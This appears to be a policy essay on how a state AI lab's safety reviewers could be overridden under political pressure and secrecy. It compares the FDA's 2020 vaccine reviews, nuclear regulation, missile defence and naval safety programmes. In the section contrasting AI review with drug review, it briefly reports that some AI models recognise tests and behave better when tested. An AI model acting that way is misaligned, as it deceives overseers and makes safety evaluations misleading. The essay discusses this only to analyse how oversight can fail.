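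The department changed its nuclear safety rules extensively, according to documents it had shared with the companies but not with the public (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*). Staff cut more than 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original, and merged seven security directives totaling over 500 pages into one of 23 pages. The new orders no longer required an engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system, and they raised the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. They also replaced a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with advice that companies should avoid them.

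The new orders also dropped ALARA, the principle that operators should keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" and not merely below the legal limit. Staff had begun removing it by August 2025, months before Energy Secretary Chris Wright formally approved the change.

The department also wanted to drop some worker safety standards on matters such as welding and respiratory protection, but those were in federal regulations, so the law required it to publish the proposal first. It did not publish the rewritten orders until about a month after Brumfiel reported on them.

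Each company could also use a "Concierge Team" whose job was to help its application through quickly, and whose members reported directly to the secretary. Brumfiel saw a risk that they could press lower-level staff to speed up safety evaluations, but he did not report any case of this.

A department lawyer said the officials' job was to make sure that the government was "no longer a barrier". Wright said that ending ALARA would reduce the economic and operational burden on nuclear energy and fit the scientific evidence. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, also thinks the principle is worth reconsidering, because regulators have often applied it too strictly. But she objected to the secrecy because public distrust has held nuclear power back before, and she would have wanted a public debate on the looser rules.

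Huff also called the timetable extremely aggressive, and other experts doubted that the new rules would help the department meet it. The department beat the deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality on 4 June, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed later that month. The Department of Energy (2026) counted Deployable Energy's Unity, which reached criticality on 30 June, as the third, though Unity belonged to a separate initiative. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X also reached criticality before the deadline. "We have surpassed that ask and delivered four!" Wright said in the department's announcement. A fifth reactor, built by Oklo in Texas, reached criticality a month after the deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

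This counts against the view that a political deadline must end in failure, but it is weaker evidence that the shorter rules are safe. At least two of the four reactors, Mark-0 and Unity, reached criticality in "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction runs but produces almost no heat. A reactor must pass this stage before it can generate electricity, but the test can't show how it will behave after years at full power. We also don't know whether the reviewers would have approved the same designs under the old rules, so we can't tell whether any approval was premature. But the president's order did change the standard, through the department's own staff and without anyone rejecting a reviewer's finding.

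### How AI review differs from drug review

The FDA judges other people's products, so it loses nothing by rejecting a vaccine. The Energy Department had more of a conflict, because private companies built the reactors but the president had told the secretary to approve three of them. In a state AI lab the conflict would be greater still. A rejection would mean the secretary's own project had failed or was late, and the secretary would have to explain this to a president who might believe China was about to take the lead.

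Reviewers inside the lab would have an advantage over the FDA's because they could watch a model's training from the start, talk to its developers every day and ask for a new test without negotiating with a company. They might find problems earlier, when fixing them is easier. The drawback is that they would be reviewing their colleagues' work.

Drug reviewers also know in advance what they are looking for, because before a large trial begins, the company names its endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as fewer cases of a disease. In 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers in advance what results it wanted, and it kept its two-month rule despite pressure from the White House. The much vaguer "may be effective" standard did little to stop the agency from authorizing hydroxychloroquine.

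AI reviewers have no agreed threshold of this kind. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that its reliability varies enormously between them. Generative models also keep changing after deployment, so a single test before use isn't enough. A reviewer may have to argue that a model is too dangerous without citing a threshold it failed to meet. The secretary can then approve the model and truthfully say that it met every requirement.

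Tests of AI can also mislead in a way that drug trials don't, because some AI models recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would in real use. Suppose a state lab runs 1,000 tests for some dangerous action and the model never takes it. By a standard statistical rule, the lab can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests, only the other 100 are good evidence of how it will behave in use, and the same rule gives a limit of about 3%. The reviewers may not know how many tests the model recognised. A secretary who wants to deploy can therefore cite the 0.3% limit, while a reviewer who wants more time can cite the 3% limit from the same results.

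## What restrained political leaders, and what secrecy would remove

In September 2020 Trump, his chief of staff and the health secretary's office all objected to the two-month rule for vaccines, but the rule stayed in place. The FDA had no legal protection against any of them. Hahn, then its commissioner, later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that it was "problematic" that superiors could reverse scientific decisions, and that the agency's independence from the health department deserved strong consideration.

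The agency instead had buffers, which make it difficult or slow for a leader to override a reviewer. Most of them depended on outsiders being able to see what was happening. A state AI lab might be classified, with only people who have security clearance allowed to know the test results, or even that the project exists.

### The standard that companies already had

The FDA published its first criteria for COVID-19 vaccines on 30 June 2020, and over the summer it told companies privately about the rule requiring two months of follow-up. In a letter that Senator Dick Durbin's office later posted, Pfizer praised the agency for being open about the June criteria. When the formal guidance reached the White House on 21 September, the leading trials were already under way. Because the companies already knew the rule, blocking the document could only keep it from the public.

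Health secretary Alex Azar made the same point. He said the FDA had already told manufacturers what it would look for, so critics were making "a mountain out of a molehill", according to The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines*. Johnson & Johnson said publicly that it would follow the FDA's advice whatever the White House did. Moderna agreed to wait until late November at the earliest, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines*. Pfizer's chief executive wrote in *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* that the company would reach the two-month mark in the third week of November and apply soon afterwards, and it applied on 20 November.

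Future of Capitalism's *At FDA, a 4 Day Thanksgiving Break* (2020) quotes Marty Makary, then a professor at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that FDA career staff had delayed the vaccine with an "unprecedented requirement" four weeks before the election. The FDA did publish the rule then, but the companies had known about it for months. His broader complaint, that career staff were too slow while people were dying, is harder to dismiss. Trump later chose Makary to run the FDA, so even if a standard survives one dispute, its critics can later be put in charge of it.

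### The pledge by nine companies

On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine vaccine developers promised to apply for authorization only after a large, late-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The trial would have to meet the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA", according to Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020).

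The pledge did not specify two months or any other follow-up period. It relied on the regulators' standard, so if the White House had forced the FDA to accept less evidence, a company could have applied with that evidence without clearly breaking its word. Only three companies had begun a late-stage trial in the United States by then, as the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis noted, so the others gave up nothing in the short run by promising to wait.

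But the pledge may have helped the leaders trust one another. A company willing to wait for good data still had to worry that a competitor would apply first. This resembles the trust dilemma described earlier, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. A public promise by all nine made it more embarrassing for any of them to rush.

The pledge was also meant to reassure the public, but it is less clear that it did. *COVID-19 vaccine* (Fulton, 2020) summarises an article in which Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School worried that the contrast between the companies' caution and Trump's promises would make people trust the vaccines less.

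### Committee papers and press leaks

The White House could hold up the FDA's guidance because of a 2019 executive order on guidance documents, which advise companies without binding them. Officials cited the order to make the FDA send its pandemic guidance to the White House budget office before publication. FDA staff got around this requirement by publishing the two-month rule in their advisory committee's papers.

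The New York Times had revealed the blockade and the committee plan the day before, on 5 October. FDA officials hoped the committee would enforce the standard even if the guidance never appeared. The committee could only advise, but it met in public, and an authorization against its advice would have been very hard to defend.

The White House cleared the guidance on 6 October. Zimmer and Weiland (2020) reported that this surprised the FDA's top officials. The leak and the committee papers came within a day of each other, so nobody can be sure which changed the White House's mind. The papers probably mattered more, because blocking the guidance no longer hid anything once the rule was online.

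The prospect of leaks had already helped the FDA in September, when Hahn could cite it in refusing to change the rule. He could do this without leaking anything himself.

Leaks could also hurt the agency. According to *White House demands to know how UK approved vaccine before FDA*, two unnamed officials told Axios in December that Hahn would have to explain why he had spent a week "vacationing". The FDA replied that he had been quarantining after a possible exposure to the virus and had worked every day.

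### Threats to resign

Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's biologics centre, said in August 2020 that he would resign if the administration approved a vaccine before anyone had shown that it was safe and effective. He was speaking on a conference call with government officials, drug executives and academics, according to Levine and Taylor (2020), in *Top FDA official says would resign*. By resigning, he said, he would tell Americans "that there's something wrong", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Top Vaccine Official Says He’ll Resign If FDA Caves To Political Pressure*. Asked whether he too would resign under pressure to release a vaccine too early, Hahn said that "all options are on the table", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Head Promises Honest Science On Vaccine Approval* (2020).

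Neither man had to carry out his threat to resign, so its effect is hard to judge. The threats also covered only the worst case. Marks, for example, did not threaten to resign over the stalled guidance.

A threat like this works only on a leader who wants the official to stay. In March 2025, under a different health secretary, a department official told Marks to resign or be fired, according to Reuters' *Top vaccine official Peter Marks forced out at FDA, WSJ reports*. Marks wrote in his resignation letter that the secretary wanted "subservient confirmation" of misinformation. He had promised in 2020 that his departure would warn the public, and the letter did so, but it did not save his job.

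### Foreign regulators

Decisions abroad both supported the FDA's caution and added pressure to move faster. The World Health Organization proposed asking for more safety data than the FDA did, which gave Marks evidence that the two-month rule was not excessive. Britain's early authorization of the Pfizer vaccine made the FDA look slow. But FDAnews' *UK Authorizes Pfizer’s COVID-19 Vaccine in World First* (2020) reported that the European Commission criticized Britain for it, so the FDA could also point to regulators who thought Britain had been hasty.

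On balance, foreign regulators did little to restrain the White House. They were useful mainly for comparison, because anyone could see that several competent agencies had looked at the same vaccine and could ask why they disagreed.

### Public trust

A leader who rushes out a vaccine may protect fewer people, because more people may refuse it. In a survey of 10,093 American adults in September 2020, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 78% were more worried that approval would move too fast, and 20% that it would move too slowly. The share who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated had fallen from 72% in May to 51%. The health research organisation KFF (2020) found that 62% feared political pressure from the administration would lead the FDA to rush its approval.

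These worries gave the industry a commercial reason to side with the reviewers. The biotech industry's trade association asked Azar to release the guidance because the public needed "full faith" in the process. The worries also gave Hahn an argument that a politician could accept without caring about the details of trial design.

They had less effect on Trump. He kept attacking the guidance in public, although Marks had privately warned colleagues that an angry tweet could damage confidence. Party loyalty may be part of the reason. In KFF's poll, 85% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans feared a rushed approval, so the president's own voters were the least worried.

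By late November the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated had recovered to 60%, according to a Pew survey reported by YubaNet. The FDA's firmness may have helped, but Pfizer had announced excellent results in the meantime, which would have raised confidence anyway.

### Which buffers mattered most

The FDA's early standard probably mattered most, because companies with their own reasons to wait had already accepted it. To get a vaccine sooner, the White House would have had to change Pfizer's or Moderna's plans as well as the standard. Bourla said Pfizer had never discussed the standard with the White House and never would.

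The year's other decisions support this. In both cases where the FDA relaxed a standard, part of the government had asked for the authorization. Rick Bright's agency applied for hydroxychloroquine in March, and the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that a senior health official had told the FDA to expect the request for plasma. Neither product had an outside owner who could ask to wait for better data. The reviewers could still refuse a government request. In August they refused the White House's letter on hydroxychloroquine, which a hospital group had submitted in July, but by then they had much better evidence that the drug didn't work.

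Others attribute the difference to a change in the FDA's attitude. Gregg Gonsalves of the Yale School of Public Health said that the agency had been unable to refuse the first two treatments but that Hahn "stood up in October", according to Pink Sheet's *Trump’s Last Minute Push for Faster COVID-19 Vaccine Could Jeopardize Uptake*. The embarrassment over plasma had certainly made Hahn more careful. Both explanations could be true, and three products are too few to distinguish between them.

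The buffers also did not face their hardest test. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November, six days after the election. If the results had come in mid-October, as Trump hoped, the White House would have had an apparently effective vaccine, with only the follow-up period delaying its release. Pfizer would have been strongly tempted too. Penn LDI's *Five LDI Senior Fellows Among 65 Top Health Experts* cites a newspaper's estimate that being ready in October could be worth billions of dollars, and describes a letter urging the company to wait until at least late November.

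For a state AI lab, this is discouraging even without secrecy. The government would own the model, so no company with a reputation to protect would have to apply for permission. Contractors might object, but the government would be their customer.

### What the public could find out

US law allows the government to keep much of a safety reviewer's work secret in a military or intelligence project, but doesn't require it to. Exceptions to three laws that normally open federal decisions to the public make this secrecy possible.

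The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It exempts properly classified records, and judges usually defer to agencies on what needs to be classified. It also exempts much of the internal advice that officials give before a decision, so an agency can often withhold a reviewer's objection even if it isn't classified. The public learned how little evidence the FDA had for hydroxychloroquine because a news organisation sued for the documents. A similar suit for records about a classified model would probably fail.

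The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most panels of outside advisers to announce their meetings and hold them in public. An agency can close a meeting to discuss classified information, and the act does not cover panels made up entirely of federal employees. The act also exempts the CIA's panels. The director of national intelligence, who now leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, can exempt that office's panels for national security reasons.

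The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, but it exempts military and foreign affairs functions and an agency's internal management. So the Pentagon could lower its own standard for testing a model without telling anyone outside the government, much as the Energy Department rewrote its reactor safety orders.

### What Congress would know

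The most tightly held military projects are special access programmes, which restrict access more than ordinary classification does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress and then wait 30 days before starting one. The committees can use that time to ask questions, and they can later refuse to fund the programme.

The law also requires yearly reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and costs. The reports don't have to include test results or objections from safety reviewers. According to a note in the code, the reporting requirement was due to end on 31 December 2021.

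If the defence secretary decides that reporting some information would harm national security, it goes only to the chair and senior opposition member of each of the four committees and two subcommittees listed in the law, at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has the same 30-day wait and a similar waiver, according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*.

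Those members would also depend on the department for information. In 2020, Congress could compare the administration's account with those of companies, outside scientists and the press. A dozen legislators who couldn't discuss a programme with their colleagues or most of their staff would need to know what to ask the department.

### What a reviewer could report

A reviewer with clearance could not lawfully give classified test results to a reporter, but could take them to an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog. Some reviewers could also go to Congress. Under the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements for contractors on intelligence work must leave them free to make disclosures to Congress.

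A 1998 law sets out how employees of the intelligence agencies can bring an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. The employee first takes it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the committees. But the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If a leader accepts everything the reviewers found but releases the model because he thinks waiting is more dangerous, he could say that an employee's objection is a difference of opinion about policy.

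Other protections have a similar gap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a 2013 defence law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", and suggests covering anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The law's current wording would be awkward for a reviewer whose tests support both a 0.3% limit and a 3% limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour, because the danger might be substantial but the reviewer couldn't yet say specifically what it was.

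The executive branch also decides who holds a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Later rules forbid officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. But retaliation is hard to prove when the official can give a security reason, and a reviewer who has lost access to the test results can't finish the review during the appeal.

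### What would remain of each buffer

| Buffer | Effect in 2020 | In a classified programme | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set early | Strong: companies planned around it | Can survive, but leaders could change it unseen | A pass mark given to Congress before testing |
| Public committee papers | Strong in October | Disappear | A panel of cleared outsiders |
| Companies' pledge | Modest | No equivalent for a government developer | Contractors' right to refuse work |
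| Press leaks | Modest, mostly as a deterrent | Rarer and riskier | Protected reports to Congress |
| Threats to resign | Unclear | Lose most of their public effect | Notice to Congress when a senior reviewer leaves |
| Foreign regulators | Mixed | Mostly disappear | Testing by trusted allies |
| Public trust | Strong for the FDA and companies, weak for Trump | Largely disappears | No close substitute |

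Some of these substitutes are weaker than they look. A panel of cleared outsiders could study a model as closely as the FDA's committee studied vaccines, but leaders could ignore its advice without anyone noticing, or replace the panel. In June 2025 the health secretary dismissed every member of the outside panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. California, Oregon and Washington had set up their own scientific review group during the pandemic, and in a joint statement released by the Governor of California (2025) they promised to keep working with medical experts. States have no way to run a similar review of a classified model.

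Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel would help if leaders didn't know about a danger, but it would not restrain a president who had read the warning and wanted to deploy the model anyway.

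In 2020 foreign regulators sometimes gave the FDA reasons to be careful. Under a secret AI programme, political leaders would instead learn about foreign work through intelligence on how fast a rival was moving. Intelligence about a Chinese model would mostly give them reasons to hurry, unless it showed that the Chinese were further behind than people had feared.

### AI that needs no public uptake

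The need to earn public trust would be the hardest restraint to replace, because a military system, or a model that only the lab's own staff use, can do its job without the public agreeing to use it.

The release inequality shows how much this could matter. Let T be the benefit a leader would lose if a hasty release put people off. Waiting for one more review is then worth it if

(r0 − r1) · H + T > c + q · V

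In the original example, the review was worth 4 units, c was 0.5 and V was 100, so the lab should wait unless q, the chance that waiting lets the rival get ahead, was above 3.5%. If a rushed release would also lose 6 units through lower uptake (T), the threshold rises to 9.5%. For a model with no public users, T is close to zero, so the threshold is again about 3.5%.

This restraint also works on leaders who care little about safety. A president who wants credit for ending a pandemic needs people to take the vaccine, so he has a selfish reason to let the reviewers finish. A defence secretary has no similar reason to wait for the reviewers of a secret model.

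Soldiers and lab staff would still have to use the system, and they might avoid one they distrusted. Hegseth's memorandum ties future funding partly to how much people use a project, so their reluctance could have some effect. But commanders can order people to use a system, and users are more likely to notice whether it is helpful than whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the government later offered the model to the public or to allies, it would need their trust again, but by then the model might have been running inside the lab for months.

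### The case that secrecy protects reviewers

Secrecy would also have removed much of the pressure on the FDA in 2020. The campaign for hydroxychloroquine began on television and quickly became a public cause. The talk show host Mehmet Oz wrote to White House officials about the drug. Steven Hatfill, the White House trade adviser's medical aide, drafted a petition that gathered at least 8,000 signatures, according to his notes. He circulated another that accused senior health officials of "mass murder" for blocking the drug, and proposed a Justice Department investigation to "shut them up for a bit". Trump called FDA staff part of the "deep state", and Hahn said the staff worried about how the public would see the agency.

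It would be very hard to organise a campaign like this about a secret model, because supporters wouldn't know what to demand or whom to blame. The president would also have nothing to announce before a party convention or an election, and wanting such an announcement was the least defensible reason for haste in 2020. He could also change his mind more easily. After Trump had publicly called hydroxychloroquine a possible "game changer", every refusal by the FDA was a public defeat for him. If a reviewer rejected a secret model, the president could accept the decision without anyone outside the project knowing he had wanted a different one.

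Secrecy also leaves some oversight in place. Inspectors general can investigate classified work. Committee members can speak more frankly in a closed hearing than in a public one, and can cut a programme's budget without publicly explaining why. People also leak classified information, despite the threat of prison, when they think something is seriously wrong, so a leader can never be certain that an override will stay hidden.

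These checks exist but are weaker than their public equivalents. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, but must then give Congress the reasons. Leaks become much less likely as fewer people know a secret and each of them risks more by talking. If 200 people know about a dispute and each has a 1% chance of telling a reporter in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If only 20 people know and each has a 0.1% chance, it is 2%.

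A president can also choose when to end the secrecy. The law on special access programmes normally requires the Pentagon to give the defence committees 14 days' notice before making a programme's classified information public, but the secretary can shorten this in exceptional circumstances. An administration could therefore reveal a new model and present it as a success shortly before an election, while the reviewer who had objected to it was still forbidden to explain why.

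Secrecy also helped the people applying the pressure in 2020. Hatfill described himself as working "from the shadows" and regularly used a personal email account. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published many of his messages only in August 2022, long after the decisions they were meant to influence.

The two disputes of 2021 are the closest thing to a comparison of private and public argument. Gruber and Krause lost the dispute over Pfizer's licence, which took place in private emails, calls and meetings, but won the one over boosters, at least for a time, after it went to a public committee. The evidence for boosters was weaker than the evidence for the original vaccine, which may explain some of the difference, but in the booster dispute the reviewers also had to argue against the president's own deadline.

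## How secret state programmes treated their own safety reviewers

Military and nuclear programmes are a better test of how secrecy affects safety review than the FDA is. Five American programmes, each under pressure from a foreign rival, employed people to judge whether the technology was safe or ready. Some reviewers worked in secret and others mostly in public, and their powers ranged from only giving advice to stopping a submarine from diving.

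### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran America's nuclear weapons programme from the late 1940s. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and also made the AEC responsible for promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

The United States did not yet need electricity from nuclear power. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the hurry to develop it mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that other countries would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Walker and Wellock were the official historians of the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, so they had some reason to stress the AEC's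 faults, but they also defend it on several points.

The Atomic Energy Commission's staff reviewed each reactor, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners made the final decision.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the usual water-cooled reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts concluded that nobody yet had enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The staff were more optimistic because the company had promised further tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not normally issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important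 program".

The commissioners partly heeded the experts by making the permit conditional, so the company had to resolve the doubts before it could run the reactor. But by then it would have spent a great deal on construction, which would make it harder to refuse a licence. The reactor, Fermi 1, eventually got its licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though the accident injured nobody.

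The AEC also tried to keep the experts' doubts private. Murray, who cast the vote against the permit, had revealed them to Congress in June. The law required the AEC to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", but the AEC offered the committee the experts' report only if it stayed confidential. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, announced in June that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony, while the permit application was still under review. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also criticises him for attending the ceremony itself during the review, but by Walker and Wellock's dates the permit came six days before the ceremony.

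Congress responded in 1957 by writing the outside panel into law, making its reports on reactor licences public and requiring a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because they were part of a bill it badly wanted, which would insure reactor owners.

The new rules did not require the AEC to publish its own research. In the 1960s utilities began ordering much larger reactors. The AEC issued construction permits for 38 reactors bigger than the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey before Oyster Creek had started running. From 1965 to 1970 the number of reviewers and inspectors grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, so each had more than four times as much work.

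If the core of a very large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building, so safety now depended on emergency cooling. The AEC nevertheless moved money from emergency cooling research to its favoured project, the fast breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

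The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote new cooling rules. It was afraid of delaying licences and losing support for the breeder. After the results became public, the AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings, which led to small but important changes in the rules and badly damaged its reputation.

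President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One successor took over research and development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety. Critics had long attacked the AEC for doing both. But President Richard Nixon had asked for a new agency during the oil crisis partly because he wanted faster licensing, so the reform was only partly a victory for the reviewers.

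Independent reviewers can miss a danger even when nobody overrules them. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the final say on reactor safety and no duty to promote reactors, but it failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which about half of the core melted. Walker and Wellock blame the accident on a stuck valve and operators' mistakes.

### Missile defence

America's ground-based missile defence uses radar to track an incoming warhead and a rocket to launch a "kill vehicle" that collides with the warhead in space. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could criticise the testing but not stop the deployment. In August 2000 the director made 50 recommendations for better tests. A few weeks later, President Bill Clinton put off the decision to deploy, saying he didn't have enough confidence in the technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later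 cut the director's office by about half.

President George W. Bush made the opposite choice on 17 December 2002, ordering the Pentagon to have a first version of the missile defence system working in 2004, mainly to defend against North Korea. Six days earlier, an interceptor had missed its target in a test because the kill vehicle failed to separate from the rocket.

GAO, Congress's auditing office, examined the programme in February 2004, seven months before the target date, and found that no part of the system had been flight-tested in the form the Pentagon was about to deploy (GAO 2004). The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, had not tried to hit a target with the new three-stage rocket and had no plans to include Cobra Dane, a critical radar, in a flight test before September. GAO's *Missile Defense* had recommended that the agency look for ways to test the radar under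 realistic conditions before the deadline.

In April 2004 GAO reported that half of the Missile Defense Agency's intercept attempts in the 2003 financial year had hit their targets, and that delays to the interceptors had pushed back tests of the ground-based system by more than ten months. The deployment date stayed the same, so the agency could do less testing before deployment. By the end of September 2004 the agency had done the work needed to field a first version, as GAO confirmed in March 2005. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors didn't leave their silos.

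Supporters could argue that an unreliable defence was better than none, but how much better depended partly on whether its interceptors shared a fault, as interceptors of the same design can. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting a warhead, independent of the others, firing four gives a 94% chance of at least one hit. If there is a 30% chance of a fault that would make all four miss, and each interceptor's overall success rate is still 50%, the chance of at least one hit falls to about 70%. Realistic tests are the best way to find a shared fault, so the agency had postponed the work that would have shown how useful its interceptors were.

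The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) argued that the system had no demonstrated ability to defend anyone and that officials' claims about it were "irresponsible exaggerations". The group had long opposed the programme, but GAO's findings support its complaint that evidence was lacking.

According to an analysis published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, overlapping design, testing and production got five interceptors into place quickly but led to unexpected costs, delays and poor performance. The agency later had to refurbish its early interceptors extensively. Years afterwards, GAO's *Mixed Progress in Achieving Acquisition Goals and Improving Accountability* reported that faults found after production had begun were still causing problems.

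Very little of this was secret. Congress and anyone who read GAO's reports knew before the deadline what the agency hadn't tested, but Congress kept funding the system. Unlike a vaccine, missile defence didn't depend on the public using it. Its failures would also stay hidden unless someone attacked, so the president could announce that he had met his deadline without an immediate test of whether the system worked.

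### Naval reactors under Rickover

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years, until 1982. His organisation designed the reactors, oversaw their construction, trained their crews and judged their safety. On paper, this was the same conflict of interest that ruined the Atomic Energy Commission's reputation. The programme was also highly classified, and the Navy wanted its submarines quickly because the Soviet Union was building its own.

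Rickover's naval reactor programme nevertheless had a very good safety record. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the House Science Committee asked one of his successors, Admiral Frank Bowman, how the programme stayed safe. Bowman described its record as flawless (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). He was praising his own programme, but a serious reactor accident on a ship with a crew of more than a hundred would have been difficult to hide for decades. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961. Both navies worked in secret and raced each other, so secrecy and rivalry can't explain the difference.

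Rickover had unusual power over his superiors. He held one post in the Navy and another in the AEC, which was legally responsible for the reactors' safety. If an admiral wanted to run a reactor in a way Rickover considered unsafe, Rickover could refuse as an AEC official. He also had friends in Congress, and when the Navy passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, which would have forced him to retire, senators pressed it to reverse the decision.

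When Admiral Hyman Rickover left Naval Reactors, President Ronald Reagan issued an order, which Congress later made law, that preserved much of this arrangement. The director has an eight-year term and direct access to both the energy secretary and the Navy secretary. A director with that long a term can outlast someone demanding a shortcut. But the fixed term probably wouldn't stop a president from firing the director, especially after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

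Rickover also had his own reasons to be careful, because a bad accident could have closed foreign ports to nuclear ships and ended the programme he had built. The Navy's leaders had a similar interest, and the crews lived close to the reactor. A developer can therefore review its own work strictly if it expects to suffer for its mistakes. A state AI lab's leaders might not expect that if they thought a model's failures would stay secret or do harm only after they had left office.

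### Submarine safety after the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank about 200 miles off Massachusetts during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. It was the most advanced attack submarine in the world, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher SSN 593 3 August 1961 10 April 1963*. The Navy was so pleased with its performance that it had already got permission to build more of the same design.

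The official inquiry found that a burst pipe had most likely flooded the engine room. The reactor shut down, and the crew couldn't empty the ballast tanks fast enough to bring the submarine up. Immediately after the accident, the U.S. Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive, even though this was during the Cold War and it did not yet know what had gone wrong.

Within two months the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only what is needed to keep water out and recover from flooding. This narrow scope helps reviewers, because it is much easier to judge whether a weld meets a standard than whether a whole submarine is safe. The shipyard must produce written evidence, such as inspection records, for every critical part. A submarine can't dive to its full depth without certification.

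Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee, at the hearing where Bowman testified, that his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can't waive those requirements, and a separate office audits the work. A manager who is running late can ask for an exception, but someone not responsible for the schedule has to approve it.

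From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk since the programme began, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, the part of the Navy that runs it. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 by now. SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the earlier period includes some primitive boats and the larger fleet of the Second World War.

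The Navy lost one more submarine, USS *Scorpion*, with 99 men in 1968. *Scorpion* had not been certified under SUBSAFE, so five years after *Thresher* the Navy was still sending some submarines to sea without completing the programme's work on them. Navy officials say SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, but this is hard to check because nobody has conclusively established the cause.

### Safety devices for nuclear weapons

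A nuclear weapon uses ordinary explosives to start the nuclear reaction. If a bomber carrying one caught fire, the explosives could go off and scatter plutonium. Heat could also damage the wiring and send a stray current to the detonators, which in the worst case would cause a nuclear explosion.

In 1968, after bomber crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium, a Pentagon committee set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. The limits were one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident.

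By 1972, engineers at the Sandia laboratory had a way to meet the stricter demands of an accident. They enclosed the firing circuit in a barrier that let power through only at two switches, called strong links. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other closes when the weapon's motion matches a real flight. Tests suggested that an accident would defeat either link less than once in a thousand times. If the links fail independently, the chance that an accident defeats both is

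1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A hot enough fire could destroy both strong links together, so the engineers added a "weak link", a part the weapon needs to explode and that is designed to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links.

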